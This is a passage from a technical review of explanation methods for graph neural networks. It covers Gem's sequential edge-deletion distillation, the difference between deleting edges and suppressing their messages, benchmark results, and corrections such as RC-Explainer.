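Δₑ = L(y, f(G without e)) − L(y, f(G)).

This is the fixed-model score used for tables and images, except that the tester deletes an edge instead of blanking an input. As before, an edge that pushes the model towards the wrong answer scores below zero.

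The GNN runs again on the graph without the edge, so everything it calculates from the graph's structure can change too. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) distinguish this from silencing the edge's message without changing the rest of the calculation, such as any scaling by the number of neighbours.

### From scores to a subgraph

The simplest way to use the scores would be to rank the edges and keep the top k. Lin and colleagues decided against this because the edges' contributions are not independent. In a graph with cycles, for instance, a node's direct neighbour can also be two steps away by another route. Their procedure, which they call distillation, deletes edges one after another:

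1. Score every edge against the full computation graph.
2. Remove the edges with the smallest scores and score the rest again.
3. Sort the edges from the lowest score to the highest.
4. Take the edges in that order. Delete each one from the current subgraph and measure the loss again. If the task calls for a connected explanation, keep only the largest connected piece before measuring.
5. If the loss has risen, put back whatever the deletion removed and record the rise as the edge's weight. Otherwise, make the deletion permanent.
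6. Sort the surviving edges by weight and delete the lightest until k remain, again keeping only the largest connected piece if the task calls for it.

The printed pseudocode differs from step 6 in two ways. It calculates each weight as the old loss minus the new one, which is negative for every surviving edge, so an ascending sort would delete the most important edge first. It also keeps deleting edges while the subgraph has k or more, which leaves k − 1. Both are probably mistakes, because the stated aim is to return the k most relevant edges. The pseudocode also does not specify how many edges to remove in step 2.

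Step 5 accepts a deletion only if the loss does not rise, so the remaining subgraph predicts the true label at least as well as the subgraph at the start of step 4. The procedure therefore uses a series of necessity tests to find a sufficient set of edges. Step 6 may raise the loss, because it deletes edges according to weights recorded earlier and doesn't check the loss again.

Distillation takes much less computation than an exhaustive search, which would have to test about a billion subsets of bonds for a molecule with 30 bonds. Scoring each bond once and then trying each deletion in turn takes about 60 runs of the GNN, plus any rescoring in step 2.

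### Two routes to the same node

A triangle shows what sequential deletion can and cannot fix. Suppose a GNN with two rounds of message passing predicts the label of node i in a triangle with nodes i, j and k. The evidence for i's label is a feature of j, which can reach i directly over i–j, or through k over j–k and then i–k. The loss is 0.1 if the evidence arrives by either route and 0.7 if it arrives by neither.

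Deleting any one edge leaves a route open, so the loss stays at 0.1 and all three edges score zero. Single deletions therefore can't rank these edges. If step 2 treated all three as tied for the smallest score and removed them together, nothing would be left to explain the prediction.

Suppose step 2 removes nothing. The three zeros tie when sorted, so their order depends on something arbitrary, such as how the software stores the edges.

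| Edge tried first | Effect on the other two | Explanatory subgraph |
|---|---|---|
| i–j | Only the route through k is left, so both its edges must stay | i–k and j–k |
| i–k | The direct route is left, so j–k can go | i–j |
| j–k | The direct route is left, so i–k can go | i–j |

If every order is equally likely, the procedure returns i–j alone two times out of three. Either result is sufficient for the prediction, but a reader would conclude from i–k and j–k that j influences i through k, and from i–j alone that k plays no part. The full graph contains both routes, so no single edge is necessary.

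Measuring the loss again after each deletion therefore prevents Gem from cutting both routes, which is an improvement on ranking the single scores. But it does not correct those scores for the overlap between edges. Gem returns one sufficient subgraph and does not show whether another exists, so a tester checking whether an explanation is unique should repeat the procedure with the tied edges in a different order.

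Exact ties are rare in a real GNN, but near-ties can be worse. Suppose deleting i–j raises the loss by 0.001 and deleting either of the other edges raises it by 0.002. Step 5 keeps any edge whose deletion raises the loss, however slightly, so it keeps all three. If k is 1, step 6 deletes i–j first, because it has the smallest weight, and then one of the others. The remaining edge cannot carry the evidence from j to i, so the loss rises to 0.7, even though i–j alone would have kept it close to 0.1. Measuring again during step 6 would not help, because i–j would already be deleted.

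Deleting i–j and i–k together raises the loss by 0.6, although their single scores in the first version of the example add up to zero. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* that the nitro group, a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms, contributes more as a whole than its two bonds do separately. Their method divides the graph into clusters and removes each cluster as a unit.

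### The independence assumption

Lin and colleagues warn that edges are correlated, but in their appendix they assume that the selections of edges are conditionally independent. This means that, given the computation graph, knowing that one edge belongs in the explanation doesn't help predict whether another does. The assumption lets them estimate each edge's importance separately.

The triangle violates it, because the two possible results are i–j alone or i–k and j–k together. If a tester instead included each edge independently with probability one half, all eight subsets would be equally likely. The tester would pick one of the two distilled explanations only a quarter of the time, and three of the eight subsets would carry no evidence from j to i.

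The assumption does not strictly contradict the warning, because Lin and colleagues present their method as an approximation, and sequential deletion accounts for some of the dependence. But the approximation is weakest in the graphs that the warning describes. In *OrphicX*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2022), three of whom had worked on Gem, acknowledged that the independence implied by Gem's distillation "might be problematic".

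### When to require a connected explanation

Whether steps 4 and 6 keep only the largest connected piece depends on the subject. For molecules, Lin and colleagues require a connected explanation because chemists attribute a molecule's tendency to cause genetic mutations (mutagenicity) to functional groups, which are connected sets of atoms such as the nitro group. *GISExplainer* (2024) requires connected explanations more generally, on the grounds that disconnected subgraphs are counterintuitive and may be unfaithful to the model.

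Lin and colleagues note that other tasks do not need the rule, because the relevant cells in a graph may form several separate groups. They cite *Towards Explainable Graph Representations in Digital Pathology* (Jaume, Pati and colleagues, 2020), which explains models that classify breast cancer from graphs of cells and their interactions.

The rule can also distort the weights. For example, a classifier might label a molecule mutagenic only if it contains both a carbon ring and a nitro group. Suppose a chain of three bonds joins the two in one molecule. Gem's molecule classifiers take the largest value of each learned feature over all the atoms, so they still include an atom after a deletion separates it from the rest. Deleting a bond in the chain may therefore barely change the prediction.

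Under the connectivity rule, the same deletion also discards the smaller piece, which contains the nitro group. The loss rises, so the procedure keeps the chain bond and gives it a large weight, but that weight reflects the importance of the nitro group. The explanation includes three bonds that the classifier does not need, which may displace bonds it does need if k is small.

Requiring the edges to be connected makes more sense when the prediction is about a single node, because messages can reach that node only along connected edges. The useful piece is then the one that contains the node, which is not always the largest.

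The rule builds in domain knowledge, so it is risky to use when testing whether a model has learned the right thing. A classifier that relied on scattered, chemically meaningless bonds could still get a tidy explanation. Running the distillation with and without the rule and comparing the losses of the two subgraphs would reveal some of these cases.

### Training a network to imitate the distillation

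Distillation needs the true label, so Gem uses the distilled subgraphs to train an explainer that works without labels. The explainer is a graph auto-encoder, a network that compresses each node into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the edges from those lists.

The encoder is a three-layer GNN that gives every node u a vector zᵤ of 16 numbers. The decoder scores the edge between nodes u and v as

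score(u, v) = σ(zᵤ · zᵥ).

Here zᵤ · zᵥ is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (0.5, 0.5) give a sum of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. Training minimises the squared difference between these scores and the contributions found by distillation. For a new graph, the tester keeps the edges with the highest scores.

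When a prediction is about one node, the explainer's input has to identify that node. Lin and colleagues therefore label each node with its distance from the target, so the target is 0 and its direct neighbours are 1, and use these labels as the explainer's node features. A prediction about a whole graph has no target node, so the labels come from the Weisfeiler–Lehman algorithm, which repeatedly relabels each node according to its own label and those of its neighbours.

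In the triangle, nodes j and k have the same distance label, since both are one step from i, and they occupy equivalent positions. The encoder therefore gives them identical vectors, and the decoder has to score i–j and i–k equally. Each distilled explanation keeps one of these edges and drops the other, so the explainer cannot reproduce either explanation. The evidence is at j, but the labels describe only the graph's structure, so the explainer cannot use them to distinguish j from k.

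*ACGAN-GNNExplainer* (2023) also trains an explainer on Granger-style scores. It weights each edge by how much the predicted probability changes when the edge is masked, and sorts the edges by these weights. In the triangle, all three edges would get a weight of zero.

### Gem's results in 2021

Lin and colleagues tested Gem on two artificial graphs and two collections of molecules:

- BA-shapes consists of a random network of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached. The GNN predicts whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside the houses.
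- Tree-cycles consists of a binary tree with 80 six-node rings attached. The GNN predicts whether a node belongs to a ring.
- Mutag contains 4,337 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in a species of *Salmonella*.
- NCI1 contains 4,110 compounds screened for activity against lung or ovarian cancer cells.

The GNNs to be explained were right on 94.1, 97.1, 88.5 and 78.6 per cent of cases respectively. The main measure was explanation accuracy, which tests sufficiency. It is the share of cases in which the GNN gives the same answer for the explanatory subgraph as for the full graph.

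Gem's two competitors, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, both learn how strongly to keep each edge. GNNExplainer does this from scratch for every prediction. PGExplainer trains one network for many predictions but, unlike Gem, needs access to the GNN's internal node vectors.

| Data set and number of edges kept | Gem | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-shapes, 5 | 93.4% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
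| BA-shapes, 9 | 99.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Tree-cycles, 6 | 86.1% | 14.3% | 94.4% |
| Tree-cycles, 10 | 95.4% | 96.1% | 89.4% |
| Mutag, 15 | 66.3% | 67.1% | – |
| Mutag, 30 | 83.4% | 80.9% | – |
| NCI1, 15 | 56.9% | 59.3% | – |
| NCI1, 30 | 72.8% | 72.0% | – |

PGExplainer has no figures for the full molecule tests because it relies on assumptions about which chemical groups matter. In the 15-edge test on the mutagenic molecules that fit those assumptions, it scored 22.5 per cent, compared with 64.0 per cent for Gem and 60.0 per cent for GNNExplainer.

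Gem's clearest success was on BA-shapes, where it scored 93.4 per cent with five edges. A house has six edges, so the GNN usually recognised a node's role from less than a complete house. The paper's headline claim of a 30 per cent improvement refers to this setting. The text describes it as an improvement over GNNExplainer, but the figures show a relative gain of 13 per cent over GNNExplainer and 30 per cent over PGExplainer. The result also depends on the experiment, since a rerun for *OrphicX* gave Gem only 64.7 per cent in the same setting.

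The results on molecules were weaker. With 15 edges, Gem scored slightly below GNNExplainer on both data sets. Its 56.9 per cent on NCI1 is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random between two classes. High scores are easier to achieve with 30 edges, because the average molecule has only about 30 bonds and the explanation can be the entire molecule.

With 15 edges, the distilled subgraphs preserved the prediction for 90.7 per cent of Mutag molecules and 82.0 per cent of NCI1 compounds, compared with 66.3 and 56.9 per cent for the trained explainer's subgraphs. But the distilled figures come from graphs used to train the GNN and the explainer's come from test graphs, so the gaps of about 25 points reflect both this difference and what the auto-encoder fails to learn. Lin and colleagues could have separated the two effects by distilling the test graphs, whose labels they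 had.

The explainer's advantage is speed. Once trained, it needed 0.05 milliseconds per Mutag molecule, compared with 5.5 for PGExplainer and 257.6 for GNNExplainer. Distilling 1,000 molecules took 90 seconds, or 90 milliseconds each. Lin and colleagues point out that a developer who has the labels can skip the explainer and use the distilled subgraphs. On these figures, that would still be faster than GNNExplainer.

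Gem has since become a standard baseline. In *CastX*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran it on mutagenic molecules, keeping 10 to 100 per cent of the edges. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.87 for Gem, 0.85 for GNNExplainer and 0.95 for their own method. They criticise Gem for measuring an edge's effect in a single graph without testing whether the effect is statistically significant. In one molecule, a carbon–carbon bond had an effect of 0.35 in the original graph but an average effect of only 0.03 across several slightly altered versions.

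### Explaining fraud alerts

*Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks* (Nguyen, Boersma and Acar, 2025) adapts Gem's distillation to Bitcoin transactions. Banks and auditors often have to justify why they flagged a customer, and a subgraph could direct an investigator to the relevant transfers. The dataset, Elliptic++, contains 203,769 transactions and 822,942 wallets, and every edge joins a wallet to a transaction. About 2 per cent of each type of node is labelled fraudulent, and most nodes have no label.

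The method examines every edge within four steps of a target wallet or transaction. It deletes each edge in turn, records the change in loss, and lists the edges whose deletion raises it. It then picks the ten highest-scoring edges that form a connected subgraph containing the target. Nguyen and colleagues describe no further measurements after the first round of scoring.

This makes redundant routes a bigger problem than they are for Gem. The graph has no triangles, because wallets connect only to transactions, but it can have cycles of four edges. Suppose a wallet shared two transactions with a known fraudster's wallet, and either transaction is enough for the model to raise an alert. Deleting any one of the four edges leaves the wallets linked through the other transaction, so all four edges score zero, none is listed, and the explanation omits the connection to the fraudster.

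Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the method with two cases.

| Target | Probability with all edges | With 10 edges | With 6 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet, classified as fraudulent | 0.84 | 0.891 | 0.96 |
| Transaction, classified as non-fraudulent | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the ten edges primarily drove each decision. The figures show that ten edges are sufficient for these two classifications, but two chosen cases are little evidence for the method in general. Nguyen and colleagues also do not report how ten randomly chosen edges would have performed.

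The model gave fraud a higher probability when it had only the selected edges, which suggests that some of the discarded edges counted in the wallet's favour. When the wallet really is fraudulent, deleting such edges lowers the loss, so the method excludes them by design. An investigator who relies on the explanation would therefore see a stronger case against the wallet than the one behind the model's original prediction. Also listing the edges with the most negative scores would make the explanation fairer.

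The scores also require labels. Most wallets and transactions have none, so a tester would have to score the unlabeled ones against the model's own prediction.

A bank would also give up some accuracy to use this model. The GNN's F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of frauds detected, was 0.806 for wallets and 0.807 for transactions. XGBoost, a popular program for boosted decision trees, scored 0.887 and 0.920. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the GNN's explanations compensate for its lower scores because they show relationships between accounts. They also caution that hidden confounders can mislead a Granger-style test, which matters if an investigator treats an edge as evidence of who took part in the fraud.

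## How dependence between edges and nodes misleads the test

Deleting part of a graph often changes other parts too, whereas blanking one column of a table leaves the other columns as they were. Deleting a node also deletes its edges, and deleting an edge can change how much weight the GNN gives to the remaining edges. The score then measures the combined effect of these changes.

### Nodes and their edges

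Explanation methods usually score either nodes or edges, a distinction that *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls fundamental. Testers who report both scores count much of the same effect twice.

Suppose a GNN with two rounds of message passing predicts the label of node t in the chain t–u–w. The only evidence is a feature of w, and losing it raises the loss by 0.6. Deleting w, u, the edge u–w or the edge t–u stops the evidence from reaching t, so each of the four scores 0.6. The scores add up to 2.4, although losing the evidence raises the loss by only 0.6. Since w has only one edge, deleting w and deleting u–w have the same effect on the prediction. A fraud investigator who saw high scores for a wallet and for its only transfer might mistake them for two pieces of evidence.

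Some methods calculate node scores directly from edge scores. *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) takes the score that PGExplainer gives an edge and assigns it to the node that sends the message. *Illuminati* (2023), a method for cybersecurity graphs, combines the scores of the messages that a node sends and receives. If a report lists such node scores beside the edge scores, agreement between the two is not evidence that either is right.

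Deleting a node also cuts off any nodes connected to the target only through it. In *GraphSVX*, Duval and Malliaros (2021) remove a node's influence by isolating it from the rest of the graph. They point out that a node three edges from the target then cannot affect it when the nodes between them are missing, so they reconnect the distant node to the target along a shortest path.

Another option is to keep the node and replace its features with average values, as Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) do in the main experiments of *TN-SHAP-G*. In the chain, node u would then score about zero, because it has no evidence of its own and still passes on the message from w. Heidari and Rabusseau treat the choice between replacing features and removing nodes as part of the definition of the scores. Replacement measures what u itself contributes, while deletion also counts what passes through u.

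Edges overlap with one another in the same way, because a message usually crosses several of them. *FlowX* (2022) therefore scores message flows, which are routes through all the rounds. In its example, removing one edge from only the first round stops four flows, and the method divides the measured effect equally among them.

### Two messages on one edge

Most GNNs treat an undirected edge as two directed edges, or arcs, with one carrying a message in each direction. A tester can score the two arcs separately or together.

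Scoring an edge's two arcs separately, one for each direction, can hide the edge's importance. Suppose a classifier detects a carbon atom bonded to a nitrogen atom by taking the strongest signal from any atom in the molecule. It can detect the pair at the carbon atom, using the nitrogen's message, or at the nitrogen atom, using the carbon's. Removing either arc leaves one of these signals intact, so both arcs score zero, even though removing both destroys the signal.

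An edge's score also depends on how the tester combines the scores for its two directions. If a GNN with one round of message passing predicts the label of node t, only the message from its neighbour j to t can affect the result, not the one from t to j. Suppose the arc from j to t scores 0.6 and the reverse arc scores zero. Adding the scores gives 0.6, the same as deleting the whole edge, but averaging them gives 0.3.

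Gem's explainer gives both directions of an edge the same score. *Differentiable graph-structured models for inverse design of lattice materials* (2023) also uses one value for both directions. *Illuminati* scores incoming and outgoing messages separately because their contributions can differ.

Some relations have a direction. For example, sending money to a fraudster is different from receiving money from one. *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2025) argues that converting a directed graph into an undirected one loses information that explanations need. Scoring the arcs separately afterwards can't recover the original direction, because the converted graph has arcs in both directions for every edge.

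### Substructures that occur together

Like columns, parts of a graph can be correlated across the training data. *MotifExplainer* (2022) notes that carbon rings appear in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, while rings with a nitro group or an amino group (a nitrogen atom with two hydrogens) tend to be mutagenic. In the Mutag data, Lin and colleagues counted nitro groups in 596 mutagenic and 97 non-mutagenic molecules, and amino groups in 501 mutagenic and 251 non-mutagenic molecules.

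If nearly all the nitro groups in a training set were attached to rings, a classifier could predict almost equally well whether it learned to respond to the nitro group alone or only to a nitro group attached to a ring, just as a model can use either of two nearly identical columns in a table. Deleting the bond between the ring and the group would produce an off-distribution input, since few training molecules would contain a detached nitro group.

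That bond can also receive a high score because of the group it attaches, like the chain bonds under Gem's connectivity rule. In one molecule, RCExplainer, the method in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), gave its highest weights to the bonds between nitrogen and carbon atoms. The paper describes this as intuitive, because masking those bonds would separate the nitro groups from the ring and push the prediction towards "non-mutagenic".

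### Deletion changes the weight of surviving edges

Suppose a node receives the messages 3, 0 and 0, averages them and outputs 1, which is the correct value. Deleting an edge that carried a 0 leaves 3 and 0, which average 1.5. The squared error rises from 0 to 0.25, so the test scores the edge as needed although it added nothing to the sum. If the tester instead keeps the edge and sets its message to zero, the node still averages 3, 0 and 0, so the output stays at 1 and the edge scores zero.

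| Messages | Correct output | Edge removed | Score if deleted | Score if silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 1 | The one carrying 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 1 | One carrying 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | Any one | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows the opposite effect. With three equal messages, deleting one leaves the average at 3, so every edge scores zero, whereas silencing one lowers the average to 2.

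Averaging also makes the scores a poor guide to which edges are sufficient. In the first example, the edge carrying the 3 has by far the highest score. But if the tester keeps only that edge, the output is 3 and the squared error is 4, four times the error from deleting it. Gem could make this mistake when k is 1. Lin and colleagues explained graph convolutional networks (GCNs), whose basic operation they describe as averaging over neighbours.

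If the messages measure how suspicious a wallet's neighbours are, an innocent neighbour lowers the average just by being there. The output therefore does depend on the edge, and the score of 0.25 is defensible as a measure of that dependence. It misleads only readers who take it as a measure of what the message contained.

GCNs usually use a more elaborate weighting than a plain average. The weight of the edge between nodes u and v is 1/√(dᵤdᵥ), where d is a node's edge count plus one, because each node also sends a message to itself. If u and v have three edges each, the weight is 1/√(4 × 4) = 0.25. Deleting one of v's other edges raises it to 1/√(4 × 3) = 0.29, even though the edge between u and v is still in place.

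*Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) estimates how a simplified GCN would change if someone removed an edge from its training graph and refitted the model. Removing the edge blocks its message and gives more weight to the other edges at both of its ends. The estimate accounts for both effects, which spread to every node within reach of the message passing. Removing a node does this for all of its edges at once, and if the node is a labelled training example, the model also loses that example.

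Attention causes a similar dependence. A GNN with attention gives each incoming message a weight, and the weights add up to one. If three messages have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the first edge doubles the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4, while silencing its message leaves them at 0.3 and 0.2.

### Silencing is not neutral either

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov recognised this problem early, in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020). They warned that a GNN trained on graphs whose nodes have many neighbours may become unstable when some nodes have few, and that many edges may be needed only for normalisation. Their method, GraphMask, therefore keeps the edge being tested and replaces its message with a learned constant.

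Many explanation methods silence messages without presenting this as a choice between two tests. *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) masks messages but calculates node degrees from the unmasked graph, so the score of a masked edge excludes the reweighting of its neighbours. The stated reason for using the unmasked graph is that the model then reproduces its original output exactly when nothing is masked. Recalculating the degrees would also achieve this, because they stay the same when nothing is masked.

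Masking a message by replacing it with zero can change a node's output even when the original message had no effect. For example, if a node takes the largest of its messages, −2 and −5, the −5 has no effect, but replacing it with zero raises the output from −2 to 0. The lattice-materials model avoids this by replacing a masked message with the smallest message in the graph.

Silencing an edge also makes the messages smaller overall, which Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) call "Scale Drift" in *NICE*. If an edge carries 20 per cent of the total squared size of the messages in a round, halving its message reduces that total by 15 per cent. In their experiments on GCNs and GINs (graph isomorphism networks, which add up messages without reweighting them), the shrinkage persisted or grew in later rounds. Part of the change in a prediction may therefore come from the smaller scale rather than the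 lost information. Deleting the edge instead does not help in a GIN, because it reduces the sum just as silencing does.

Luo and colleagues replaced a message with random noise of the same size. On two tasks about rings in molecules, they kept the edges known to be correct and altered the rest. Masking the rest worsened the prediction by 0.57 and 0.36 on their measure, while replacing their messages with noise worsened it by only 0.02 and 0.14.

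But when they kept random edges instead, noise worsened the prediction by only 0.04 and 0.13. A removal method should worsen the prediction more when it keeps the wrong edges, but with noise the damage barely differed between right and wrong edges. Even so, their complete explanation method, which adds two steps, recovered the known edges better on average than the strongest competitor across eight benchmarks.

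### When deletion and silencing agree

Di Mauro and colleagues call the two procedures structural deletion, which recalculates degrees and attention, and message suppression, which does not. They prove that both give the same output if every round of message passing meets two conditions:

1. Adding messages of zero never changes the combined message.
2. The weight of an edge does not depend on which other edges exist.

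The proof is by induction on the rounds. All nodes start with the same values under both procedures. After deletion, a node combines the surviving messages, and the second condition keeps their weights unchanged. After suppression, it combines the same messages plus some zeros, which have no effect under the first condition. Every node therefore has the same value under both procedures after the first round, and the same argument applies to each later round. The final predictions are then equal, provided that they depend only on the nodes' final values.

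They illustrated the theorem on a small graph with untrained models, trying every possible set of removed edges. The last column gives the largest difference in a logit between the two procedures. A logit is the raw score for a class before the model converts it to a probability.

| Model | Zeros make no difference | Weights ignore other edges | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, which sums messages | Yes | Yes | 0 |
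| GCN, which weights by degree | Yes | No | 0.605 |
| GATv2, which uses attention | Yes | No | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE with averaging | No | Yes | 0.410 |

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A model that averages its messages and then multiplies by their number breaks both conditions, but the violations cancel because the result is the sum of the messages. The size of the reweighting also does not predict the size of the difference. Raising the weights of two messages, 1 and −1, by 2 each leaves the total unchanged, whereas raising the weight of a single message of 1 by 1 changes the total by 1.

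### An experiment with both procedures

A method that ranks edges by importance has to remove them by either deletion or suppression, and so does a tester who later evaluates the ranking. Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether the ranking does better when both use the same kind of removal.

The experiments covered 22 of the 27 possible combinations of nine graph data sets (four artificial and five real) and three architectures (GIN, GCN and GATv2). Each combination had 40 models, trained with ten random seeds at each of four depths, from two to five rounds of message passing. Predictions were explained on up to 50 test graphs per model.

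The rankings come from Integrated Gradients, which puts a gate on every arc, opens all the gates gradually from 0 to 1, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each gate along the way. The ranking is deletion-based if the gate comes before the model calculates degrees or attention, and suppression-based if it is on the finished message.

They then removed the top-ranked arcs in steps of 10 per cent, up to half of all arcs, and recorded how far the logit of the originally predicted class fell. They did this for both rankings under both procedures, which gives four combinations. The area under each curve measures how much the removed arcs mattered to the output. Two differences between these areas summarise a cell:

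- the deletion advantage is the area for the deletion-based ranking minus the area for the suppression-based one, when the tester evaluates both by deletion;
- the suppression advantage is the area for the suppression-based ranking minus the area for the deletion-based one, when the tester evaluates both by suppression.

The sum of the two differences is the interaction. If it is positive, each ranking does better relative to the other under its own evaluation procedure than under the other's. If both differences are positive, each ranking outperforms the other under its own procedure.

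The GIN cells served as controls because the theorem predicts no difference between the two procedures for them. In all nine, the procedures gave logits within 0.00001 of each other, which is consistent with rounding error. Di Mauro and colleagues excluded the two remaining cells for Tox21, a collection of compounds tested for toxicity, because the models gave nearly the same answer for every molecule. That left eight GCN cells and three GATv2 cells.

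The interaction was positive in 10 of these 11 cells, and for all ten random seeds in each of those 10. In nine cells, each ranking won under its own procedure. The table shows five of the 11 cells.

| Cell | Deletion advantage | Suppression advantage | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 |
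| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

On Synth-Dist, an artificial task about the distance between two shapes, the suppression-based ranking did better even when the tester evaluated it by deletion. On BA-2Motifs, where the model identifies which of two shapes a graph contains, the confidence interval for the interaction included zero. The estimate also changed with depth, from 0.43 with two rounds to −0.92 with four.

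The results depended somewhat on which output the researchers measured and what they removed. When they used the predicted class's probability instead of its logit, the interaction was again positive in 10 cells, but not the same 10. When they treated the two arcs of each edge as one unit, the interaction was positive and each ranking won under its own procedure in all 11 cells. Removing a single arc leaves the message in the other direction intact, so it changes the graph differently from removing both.

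A ranking built with one procedure can be expected to do well when tested with the same procedure. An explanation method can therefore score well on a benchmark because it removes edges in the same way as the benchmark does. Gem deletes edges, whereas the version of GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, masks messages after normalisation. Comparing the two by deletion could favour Gem even if its explanations are no better.

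The evidence for GNNExplainer itself is weaker. When Di Mauro and colleagues built deletion-based and suppression-based versions of it, each version beat the other under its own procedure in only four of the 11 cells. When they evaluated the standard version's rankings under both procedures, the areas differed clearly in seven cells, but suppression gave the larger area in five and deletion in two. Restarting GNNExplainer on the same graph often produced quite different rankings, and they had not reliably settled even after 1,600 training steps. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore call this part of the study exploratory.

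They do not claim that either procedure is the correct one, that a larger area means a better explanation, or that their results rank the explanation methods. A large area shows that the output is sensitive to a particular kind of removal, but not that the edges have a causal effect in the world. They also do not estimate how common the interaction is beyond the cells they tested. All three GATv2 cells used molecules, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of attention from the effect of using molecular data.

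Whether to delete an edge or suppress its message depends on the question. A bank that wants to know whether its model would still have flagged a customer if a transfer had never happened should delete the edge and let the model recalculate its weights. A developer who wants to know whether the model used the information sent along that edge should suppress the message. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend running both tests when the question doesn't make clear which one to use, and reporting the procedure, output, target class and unit of removal.

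## Corrections for dependent edges and nodes

Gem scores an edge by deleting it from a graph that still contains nearly everything else, so edges that carry the same evidence can each score low even if the prediction depends on that evidence. The two main corrections are RC-Explainer and OrphicX. RC-Explainer builds an explanation from an empty graph and scores each edge together with the edges already chosen. OrphicX scores a few learned factors instead of edges, then uses the most influential factors to select edges.

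### Starting from an empty graph

RC-Explainer comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, and is unrelated to the similarly named RCExplainer mentioned earlier. At each step, the procedure adds the edge that most raises the GNN's probability for its original answer. Write S for the edges chosen so far, p(S) for the probability of that answer when the GNN receives only those edges, and p for its probability on the whole graph. The effect of adding edge e is

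effect = p × ln[p(S with e) / p(S)].

The factor p is the same for every candidate, so it does not change their order. The logarithm is the drop in cross-entropy loss from adding e to S, with the model's own prediction as the label. Gem instead starts from the full graph and uses the true label.

In one example from Wang and colleagues, a GNN classified a molecule as mutagenic. A gradient-based method, which scores edges by how sensitive the loss is to them, ranked a nitrogen–carbon bond first. Wang and colleagues attribute this ranking to such bonds often connecting to nitro groups. The GNN's output for a few bonds at a time supports this explanation.

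| Bonds given to the GNN | Probability of "mutagenic" |
|---|---|
| One N–C bond | 0.31 |
| The N–C bond and a C=C bond | 0.35 |
| One N=O bond | 0.72 |
| Two N=O bonds | 0.95 |

Before multiplying by p, adding the second N=O bond scores ln(0.95/0.72) = 0.28, and adding the C=C bond scores ln(0.35/0.31) = 0.12. The probabilities show that N=O bonds are much better evidence for this GNN than the N–C bond, but give less support to the idea that the two N=O bonds reinforce each other. Suppose the GNN gave 0.5 to an empty graph and 0.72 to either N=O bond alone. Each bond would then add 0.22, and addition would predict 0.94 for the pair, close to the observed 0.95.

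### Redundant edges and edges that need each other

Starting from an empty graph solves the triangle problem, where every edge scored zero because evidence at node j could reach node i directly or through k. Adding i–j to the empty graph lets the evidence reach i and lowers the loss from 0.7 to 0.1, while adding either of the other edges alone leaves the loss unchanged. The procedure therefore picks i–j first, and the other two edges then score zero.

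Choosing edges one at a time works less well when edges help only in combination. In the chain t–u–w, where the evidence about t is at w, neither edge helps until the other is present. Both therefore look irrelevant at the first step, whereas deleting each from the full graph would give both full credit. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025), a review, credits this kind of reward with capturing coalition effects that independent scores miss, but that is true only if at least one member of the coalition is chosen first.

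RC-Explainer replaces the independence assumption with the assumption that each useful edge has a visible effect as soon as it is added to the edges already chosen. It also assumes that the GNN's output is meaningful when the input is a fragment of two or three edges.

Gem's individual scores test whether the prediction needs each edge, while RC-Explainer looks for a small set of edges that is sufficient for the prediction. The edge i–j therefore receives full credit even though the prediction does not need it, because the evidence could also arrive through k.

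### Learning which edge to add

Adding edges one at a time avoids testing every possible set. Choosing four bonds from a typical Mutag molecule, which has 31, takes only 31 + 30 + 29 + 28 = 118 runs of the GNN. But choosing 60 edges one at a time from a social network with 595 edges still takes 33,930 runs, and the search has to start again for every new graph.

Wang and colleagues replace this search with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good choices. The system here is a policy network that chooses the next edge:

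1. A second GNN reads the whole graph and gives every node a list of numbers. The policy network combines the lists of an edge's two end nodes to describe the edge.
2. It combines this description with one of the edges chosen so far, and gives the candidate a score. Each class of prediction has its own final scoring layers.
3. It converts the candidates' scores into probabilities and draws one edge.
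4. The reward is the effect of that edge, plus 1 if the chosen edges now produce the original answer and minus 1 if they do not.
5. Training raises the probability of choices that earned high rewards.

The ±1 term is usually the largest part of the reward. If p is 0.9 in the molecule above, adding the second N=O bond gives a reward of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Adding the C=C bond gives 0.11 − 1 = −0.89, because a probability of 0.35 makes the answer "non-mutagenic". The policy therefore learns mainly to reach a sufficient set quickly.

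The training formula rewards each choice only for its immediate result. The policy gets no extra reward for choosing an edge that becomes useful two steps later, so it has the same difficulty with the chain as the step-by-step search.

### Results on molecules, discussions and scenes

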